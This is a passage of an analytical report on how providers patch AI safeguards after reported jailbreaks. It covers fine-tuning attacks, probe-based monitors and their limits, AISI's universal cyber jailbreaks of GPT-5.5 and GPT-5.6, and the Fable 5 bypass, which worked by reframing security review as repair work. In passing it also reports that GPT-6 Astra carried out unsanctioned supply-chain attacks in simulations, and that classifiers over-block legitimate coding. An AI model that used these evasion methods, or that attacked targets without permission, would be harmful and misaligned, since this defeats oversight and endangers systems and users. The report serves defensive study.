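This repair targets the information that made the attack possible, so it should stop more variants than a filter for known malicious prompts would. But Labunets and colleagues doubt that limiting settings is a lasting fix. Honest developers need to adjust those settings, because the best learning rate depends on dataset size and low rates often make training more stable. Tightening the limits too far would therefore make the service less useful to them. The researchers also considered having the service shuffle the examples differently for every job, but expected that attackers could work around this.

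The fix may not have covered all of Google's services. Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for businesses, had allowed the same very low learning rate as the Gemini API. The researchers tried to check it again in April 2025, but authorisation errors prevented them. The new limits on the Gemini API soon no longer applied to any model. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, in May 2025 the company retired the last model customers could fine-tune there, but Vertex AI still supported fine-tuning.

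### Evidence missing from the published cases

All four attacks succeeded. Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so these cases cannot show how often attacks fail. Each case does show that a particular set of checks failed on a particular date. In all three OpenAI cases, the data filter blocked openly harmful examples, but the researchers succeeded with data that it did not flag as harmful.

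Providers also make changes without announcing them. Around January 2025, while Labunets and colleagues were testing their attack on GPT-4 models, OpenAI raised its minimum learning rate from 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers had not yet prepared a report for OpenAI and knew of no explanation for the change. It may have been a security fix prompted by someone else's report, or unrelated to security.

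Such changes make it harder for outsiders to verify a fix. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed the company's safety checks, although the same data and settings had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the rejection was a mistake. A researcher who retries a reported attack and sees it fail can't easily tell whether the provider has fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated or made an error of this kind.

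There is too little data to estimate how long repairs usually take, because only the Google case has both a date for the report and a date for a change that the provider linked to it. The success rates are not comparable because Pelrine and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, Halawi and colleagues used disguised requests, and Kazdan and colleagues used a different set of questions. The fall from 99.4% on GPT-4 in 2024 to 57% on GPT-4o in 2025 therefore does not show that OpenAI's service became safer. These cases also provide no evidence about whether criminals have used any of the methods.

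### A monitor that reads the model's internal activity

When Halawi and colleagues asked their disguised model to judge its own answers, it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, compared with 4.2% for the original GPT-4. A provider can't rely on this check, because an attacker could also train the model to label its harmful answers as safe. But the result suggests that a model has to represent a harmful request internally to answer it, however the request is disguised.

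Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a monitor on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. A person sends a request to a fine-tuned model, and the monitor records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. It uses those from one middle layer, at the last word of the input.
2. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, turns these numbers into a probability that the request is harmful.
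3. The provider blocks the request if the probability is above a chosen threshold, or sends borderline cases for review.

The team fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Some learned harmless tasks, such as answering questions about proteins, and others learned to respond to disguised harmful requests. The team trained the probe on activations from both groups, using four disguises, then tested it on three disguises left out of training. Two were variants of familiar types and one was new.

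The researchers compared the probe with three alternatives: OpenAI's moderation tool, which is an ordinary content filter; a separate model, which was a version of Claude told to watch for disguised messages; and a self-check, in which the fine-tuned model judged its own inputs. The last column gives the range of accuracy on models that customers might have fine-tuned for legitimate purposes.

| Monitor | Unseen disguise, familiar type (1) | Unseen disguise, familiar type (2) | Unseen disguise, new type | Legitimately tuned models |
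|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6–100% |
| Self-check | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Separate model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 65.9–99.8% |

The probe was the most consistent across disguises, though it did not have the best score on every one. Consistency matters because an attacker can choose whichever disguise a monitor handles worst. The separate model caught every example of several disguises but only 45.8% of another, which was among those used to train the probe. The probe's lowest score was 96.8%, on a variant of a familiar type rather than on the new type.

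At that rate, someone who sent 100 disguised requests would get about three past the monitor and set off about 97 alerts. A provider that closed accounts after a few alerts would probably stop this person early. This assumes that the misses are random. An adaptive attacker would look for a disguise that the probe misses consistently, and Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against such an attacker. The probe also makes mistakes on legitimate models. Its lowest accuracy there, 99.6%, would mean about 4,000 mistakes in a million requests.

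When the researchers trained the probe only on undisguised requests, it generalised poorly to disguised ones. Adding a single type of disguise to the training data improved it greatly. They had not trained it against a newer class of attack in which the model's answers are themselves harmless. Davies and colleagues described that class in 2025, arguing that filters that judge items one at a time have a general limit.

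Anthropic funded part of the work, and the two researchers who began it continued as contractors for the company. The experiments cover only one model and one family of attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared defences that act before, during and after training. They found that a defence designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, which is a reason not to rely on any single check. They also confirmed on more recent open models that harmless examples alone can damage a model's safeguards.

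### Access and checks in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start training jobs. From 6 January 2027, no customers will be able to start them. OpenAI's notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that security flaws led to the closure.

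OpenAI's restrictions on new fine-tuning jobs do not affect models that customers have already fine-tuned. Those models will remain available until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will happen on 14 January 2027. If someone has weakened the safeguards of one of these models without being noticed, they can keep using it until then.

In June 2026, customers with access could still train GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on examples. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, in which the customer supplies an automatic grader that scores the model's answers. OpenAI offered this method only for o4-mini, an older reasoning model.

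After a training job ends, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence and self-harm. If too many answers in one category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which one. In 2025 Microsoft described similar checks on its Azure cloud. It screened the data before training and tested the model before release, and it did not charge for a job that failed because of harmful data. Clear explanations help honest customers correct their data, but an adaptive attacker can also learn from them which check to work around. Halawi and colleagues' model would be hard to catch with tests like these because it misbehaved only when a request was disguised.

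Kazdan and colleagues' test shows that Anthropic's models have been available for fine-tuning through Amazon. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI-assisted programming, wrote in 2026 that Amazon's Bedrock service still offered Claude fine-tuning to business customers. Tessl's account is second-hand, and it is unclear which Claude models customers can train or how Amazon checks the results.

Google continues to offer fine-tuning on its cloud platform, which its guides now call the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample code, a far newer model than any OpenAI lets customers train. The platform also offers preference tuning. Customers can set how many times training passes through the data, how much of the model it may adjust, and a multiplier for the learning rate, which Google restricted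 on the Gemini API after the Fun-tuning report. Labunets and colleagues could not determine in April 2025 whether Google had applied an equivalent limit on the cloud platform, and the question matters more now that Google's customers fine-tune its models there.

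## Case reports: UK government testers and OpenAI's successive fixes

AISI's testers attack OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI changes them, and the same testers attack again. The researchers who reported fine-tuning flaws rarely had a chance to test the repair. AISI began with protections against biological misuse in 2025 and had moved on to cyber misuse by 2026. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

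### What AISI's testers can see

The arrangement is voluntary, and AISI has a similar one with Anthropic. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies have given its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the biological tests in some detail. AISI began red-teaming the safeguards, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, in May 2025. It continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly once a week. An ordinary user who tries a jailbreak sees only an answer or a refusal. OpenAI gave AISI much more:

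- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of having some safeguards switched off, to test others separately

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts, so AISI's testers could make any number of failed attempts. A user who sent the same series of attacks might have been banned partway through.

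AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. A few of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any moderation.

By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal attack on the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker and eventually banned them. This is good evidence that repeated fixes can make an attack harder, although OpenAI published no figures on how long the attack took to develop or how many flags it triggered.

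OpenAI repaired conventional flaws in the same product much faster. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The vulnerabilities, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The work on biological jailbreaks took months, and universal attacks were harder to find afterward but still possible.

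### GPT-5.5: a fix that AISI could not check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak that obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools to work through a long task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the attack took "six hours of expert red-teaming to develop". Someone who already had the jailbreak could presumably use it much faster.

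OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI does not explain the issue further. CERT/CC's procedure for software includes confirmation from the reporter, but GPT-5.5 went on sale without it.

Other outside testers did test the later safeguards. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate red-teaming campaigns. It does not say the same of AISI's jailbreak, so the updates may have stopped it completely, partly or not at all.

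### The safeguards on GPT-5.6

The next release, in July 2026, was a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards:

1. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that break OpenAI's biological, chemical and cyber policies, including requests disguised by a jailbreak.
2. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Only Sol and Terra have this layer.
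3. A two-stage monitor scans every conversation. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, the "safety reasoner". This model decides which type of threat the answer represents, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high.
4. Account enforcement looks at behaviour over time. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it.
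5. Tiered access reserves the most sensitive help for vetted users, such as security teams and biology laboratories. OpenAI still monitors these users and still refuses them the most dangerous help.

The activation classifiers resemble the probe that Youstra and colleagues tested on disguised requests. OpenAI trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that one trick defeats both.

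None of these layers is complete. On a deliberately difficult test set that included borderline cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. The rates in everyday use could be quite different. Sol's refusal training was also slightly weaker than GPT-5.5's on severe biological requests, with 94.3% of answers judged safe compared with 95.8%. In exchange, Sol wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3%.

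OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, so the estimate measures how strict the safeguards are, not how many attackers they stop. OpenAI lets people using ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### Reproducing, mitigating and retesting

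When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards, and tries the jailbreak again. The best-documented example began with OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

OpenAI tested the strongest jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the model solved the task and the attack got past every safeguard across potentially hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the success rate was 10%, and it fell to 0% after further changes.

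This shows that OpenAI stopped the attack it had found. It includes no figure for altered versions, so it does not show whether the changes stopped the whole technique or only one form of it.

Outside testers followed the same cycle. Four private red-teaming organisations tested for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found. AISI and OpenAI also went through several rounds. AISI's testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

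AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far", and its testers often needed only hours to develop one. Some let the model complete long tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also "appeared to preserve" the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

At launch, OpenAI wrote that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" AISI had reported. OpenAI claimed less here than it did about the private testers' findings, and it did not say whether AISI confirmed the fixes. AISI expected further red teaming "to surface similar jailbreaks".

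#### What the repeated rounds reveal about the fixes

AISI's results show that jailbreaks were still possible after OpenAI's fixes, but they do not show why. If the later jailbreaks exploited the same weakness as the earlier ones, the fixes were partial. But if each jailbreak exploited a different weakness, every fix could have been complete, and the system had many flaws. AISI's use of the word "similar" favours the first explanation but does not settle the question.

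The time AISI needed to find a jailbreak in each round would be more informative. If it took an hour in the first round and three days in the last, the fixes would be making attacks much harder even though AISI succeeded every time. OpenAI does not give those times, the number of rounds or the number of jailbreaks. AISI had listed no separate post about GPT-5.6's safeguards on its blog by late October, so the public account of these rounds comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to exaggerate its failures, but it chose which details to release.

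There is some evidence that jailbreaking is taking more effort elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies (2025), the time needed to jailbreak some models was reported to have risen from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards, because a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

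By that measure, six hours for GPT-5.5 is a fairly strong result. But the times come from different kinds of request and perhaps different levels of access, so they do not form a single trend.

#### Whether real attackers could do the same

AISI's speed is a poor guide to how quickly a criminal would succeed. Its testers are specialists, and they could see how the classifiers labelled an attempt and how the safety reasoner judged it, which someone with an ordinary account has to guess. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need longer, but nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

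Account enforcement might widen the gap. In the 2025 biological tests, AISI's attempts triggered enough flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been caught. OpenAI has not published how many flags the GPT-5.6 cyber tests triggered. Hundreds would probably have got an ordinary account banned, but if there were only a few, a capable outsider might have got through unnoticed.

Unlike AISI, attackers can also keep going long after a round of testing ends, spread their attempts across several accounts and share any method that works. They may need less skill in future, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

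### Do narrow jailbreaks matter less?

OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks over those that work for only one task. It argues that serious cyber misuse "requires dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and that if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially".

The argument is sound if a single blocked turn ruins the operation. The table assumes that an attacker gets each prohibited turn past the safeguards 90% of the time and that the turns are independent. It compares attempts that end at the first block with attempts in which the attacker can retry the blocked turn.

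| Turns that need a jailbreak | Chance of finishing if one block ends the attempt | Average number of tries if the attacker can repeat a blocked turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 6 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 56 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 111 |

In the middle column, an attacker facing 50 prohibited turns would have to start over about 190 times on average, and one facing 100 turns nearly 38,000 times. This is the exponential growth in effort that OpenAI describes. In the right-hand column, doubling the number of turns only about doubles the number of tries.

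The argument therefore depends heavily on account enforcement. An attacker who can repeat blocked turns would still hit about six blocks in a 50-turn operation. If OpenAI restricts the account after six blocks, the attacker may have to start again, and the attack takes far more effort. If OpenAI tolerates the blocks, or the attacker can continue from another account, the effort stays modest.

An operation may also need a jailbreak for only a small share of its turns. OpenAI allows debugging, security education and human-led searches for vulnerabilities because defenders need them, and an attacker can do some of the work within those rules. If only five turns out of 100 are prohibited, the first row of the table applies, and the attacker has a better than even chance of success even if a single block ends the operation.

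Some harmful operations are also shorter. OpenAI's main concerns are attacks on industrial control systems, self-spreading attacks on widely used software, and multibillion-dollar intrusions into banks, all of which would take sustained work. But OpenAI also wants to stop people with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. One narrow jailbreak that produced a reusable attack tool could help such a person a great deal.

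The CyberGym result somewhat supports OpenAI's view that long tasks are hard to complete under these safeguards. Each additional step gave the safeguards another chance to intervene, and even before the final changes, blocking reduced the success rate of a strong universal jailbreak from 83% to 10%.

The argument does not apply to what AISI found. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker does not need to devise a new method for each turn, and some of those AISI found worked throughout long tasks without an apparent loss of capability. OpenAI has a reasonable case for fixing universal jailbreaks first, but this is not reassuring while testers keep finding them.

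### Later tests on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a broader view of the threat when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still puts reusable attacks first but also covers narrow jailbreaks that enable an important step towards severe harm. It warns that a user can combine individually permitted steps across "sessions, accounts, products, and tools". For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI now makes the model refuse more requests and gives the monitoring system more context to spot cyber abuse.

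OpenAI has also broadened its retesting. It retried earlier cyber jailbreaks, along with systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The variations are a harder test than the old prompts, but OpenAI chose them itself, and an adaptive attacker might choose others.

When OpenAI searched for entirely new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and is still testing them. Four private organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which include how much of its capability the model retains when jailbroken.

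The model itself has become harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests measured refusal training alone, without the classifiers and monitors. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

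OpenAI's account of these safeguard tests does not include a round of jailbreaking by AISI, so it cannot be compared directly with the GPT-5.6 results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a different kind of test, run before release, which checked whether the model would attack targets without permission. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

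AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards for the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026). Both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built without a deliberate way in. The result indicates how much capability an attacker could gain from a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards, but not how hard they are to bypass.

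## Case report: the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a new model, Claude Fable 5, for almost three weeks because of one reported jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic considered the finding far less serious than a universal jailbreak, and AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released them. The government disagreed with Anthropic, and they had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

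### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied, and writes that it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

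| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find the bypass and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon raises the finding with US officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
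| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order required government approval before Anthropic made the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut everyone out, although the order did not ban the models outright.

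### How the finding reached the government

Amazon first told the developer, as coordinated disclosure recommends. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

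Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a Reuters source who also said Jassy was one of several technology leaders with concerns. These accounts are compatible if Jassy's remark came first and the written report followed. They leave open whether Amazon's finding alone would have prompted the order.

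The two sides disagree more sharply about Friday, 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that officials saw export controls as a last resort and that Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico also reported that officials felt they had "proof" of a national security concern.

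Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak. By the end of the day, Anthropic's staff were arguing to officials that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same. It is unclear whether they knew before the deadline period began that this was the jailbreak the government meant.

Sources also differ on what would have satisfied the government. Herrera and Nolan report a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, while Axios' source at Anthropic recalled only a demand to remove them. The option of a fix made little practical difference, since nobody could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. Project Zero's shortest deadline for software flaws is seven days. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of "dismissing" the problem as isolated.

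When the finding was reported, the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to the earlier Mythos model. Fortune reported denials that the order was connected to the military dispute. The government acted on a report about one jailbreak after the model had been public for three days. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

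Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed publicly in June to have jailbroken Fable 5. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention this claim in their accounts of the government's decision. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that every jailbreak reported was minor. It did not name Pliny or explain how it had assessed individual public claims, so readers cannot tell from its statement how serious Pliny's claimed jailbreak was.

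### What the Amazon researchers found

The best outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps.

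People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the result differently. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was worried Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw. Anthropic confirms that the model produced such code for one vulnerability. Both descriptions can be true of the same code. A defender can test a patch by running code that triggers the flaw, and the same code can help an attacker trigger the flaw on an unpatched machine.

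Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because they got the help defenders need every day. Kahn (2026) summarises her position a little more cautiously, saying that the jailbreak was easy but Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. Their request shows how much defenders value these models, but it adds little evidence about the finding, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the report.

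### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a group it calls the safety margin. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

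To see why a wider margin helps against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 25 points. The provider can block requests that score 50 or more, or widen the margin by blocking those that score 20 or more.

| Request | Original score | Disguised score | Blocked from 50? | Blocked from 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
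| Plan an attack on a power grid | 90 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Write an attack on a bank's server | 70 | 45 | No | Yes |
| Find a common flaw in a web page | 40 | 15 | No | No |

With the wider margin, the disguise gets only the least dangerous request through, so the attacker has technically bypassed the safeguard but gained little. The wider margin also now blocks an honest programmer whose debugging request scores 25. A stronger disguise that lowered scores by 55 points would still get the attack on the bank's server through.

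Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three groups on this basis. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such help. The company put Amazon's finding in the minor group, as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic set out which requests the classifiers should catch:

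| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

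These categories support most, but perhaps not all, of Anthropic's description. Finding well-known flaws is low-risk dual use. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic writes in the same post that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one piece of demonstration code may therefore be something the classifiers should have stopped, rather than a harmless request in the margin, though a defender would call it a patch test. Which description fits depends on how much of the work the model did rather than the researchers, and the public accounts do not give enough detail to tell.

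### The new classifier and the 99% figure

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

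Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 limits what the fix withholds, because Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration code. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but someone could in principle get an equivalent answer from it. This approach makes sense if the aim is to keep Fable 5's special abilities away from attackers, but it would make little sense if the answers in Amazon's report were themselves dangerous.

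The 99% figure covers only attempts that use one technique, so it doesn't measure the share of all jailbreak attempts that the classifier blocks. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with one method and 40% with another. If attackers use both equally often, it blocks about 70% of attempts. Once they notice that the second method works better and switch to it, the classifier blocks 40%, and the provider can still truthfully report 99% for the first method.

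Anthropic has not said how many attempts it tested, how much their wording varied, or whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. It says the classifier targets the "behavior" in the report, which suggests the classifier may also catch other wordings that lead to the same result. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it more narrowly, as a single filter tuned to one technique. Success rates for reworded attempts and for different methods of getting the same help would show which description is closer.

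FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, independently tested other jailbreaks on four leading models. It tested them under identical conditions to estimate how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. These results are better evidence of Fable 5's overall resistance than the 99% figure because they don't depend on a single technique. They can't show how much the new classifier contributed, since Fable 5 already had strong safeguards before June.

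The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no rate from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra protection justifies the inconvenience. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her second prediction was right, at least in direction. Her first was too strong if the 99% figure is accurate, although blocking one route to the behaviour is much easier than removing it.

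False alarms were still a problem in October, when Anthropic published *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative enough to block most cyber work, and says the company is still trying to reduce false alarms for secure coding. Anthropic's main remedy is to let vetted security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. Everyone else keeps the strict safeguards, which stop honest and dishonest users alike.

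The government accepted a partial fix. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had been insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Axios reported that Anthropic had argued before launch that no provider could offer perfect resistance, and that the realistic goal was to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. The government lifted the controls after the company had blocked one technique almost completely and offered closer cooperation. Anthropic promised earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test new safeguards independently. Officials should now hear about a serious jailbreak from Anthropic rather than from the head of another company.

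### Whether weaker models could do the same work

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon had not obtained anything special. When it ran the report's tasks on other models, it found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

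Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because its most advanced models were off the market, and the claim that the jailbreak added nothing supported their return. It chose which models to test, ran the tests and judged the answers, and it has not published the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. But it named the models it tested, including some from two competitors, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the work. They could easily have exposed a false claim. Moussouris's account also makes the result plausible, because some of the test code contained flaws that were already public.

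The same detail limits what the comparison can show. If the test code contained only flaws that ordinary models can find, ordinary models were bound to match Fable 5 on it. A more important test would have used the technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This could mean that the researchers never asked for such capabilities or, much more reassuringly, that they asked and other safeguards stopped them. Axios' sources described the finding as access to portions of Mythos that threaten national security, but gave no example of a task that other models could not do.

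Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it is about the strength of the safeguards, so it doesn't confirm the claim about weaker models. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his side had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say that the original finding had been harmless.

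On balance, the evidence favours Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained, but it is much weaker on what a more ambitious attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies can rate the severity of a flaw with the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates findings as informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

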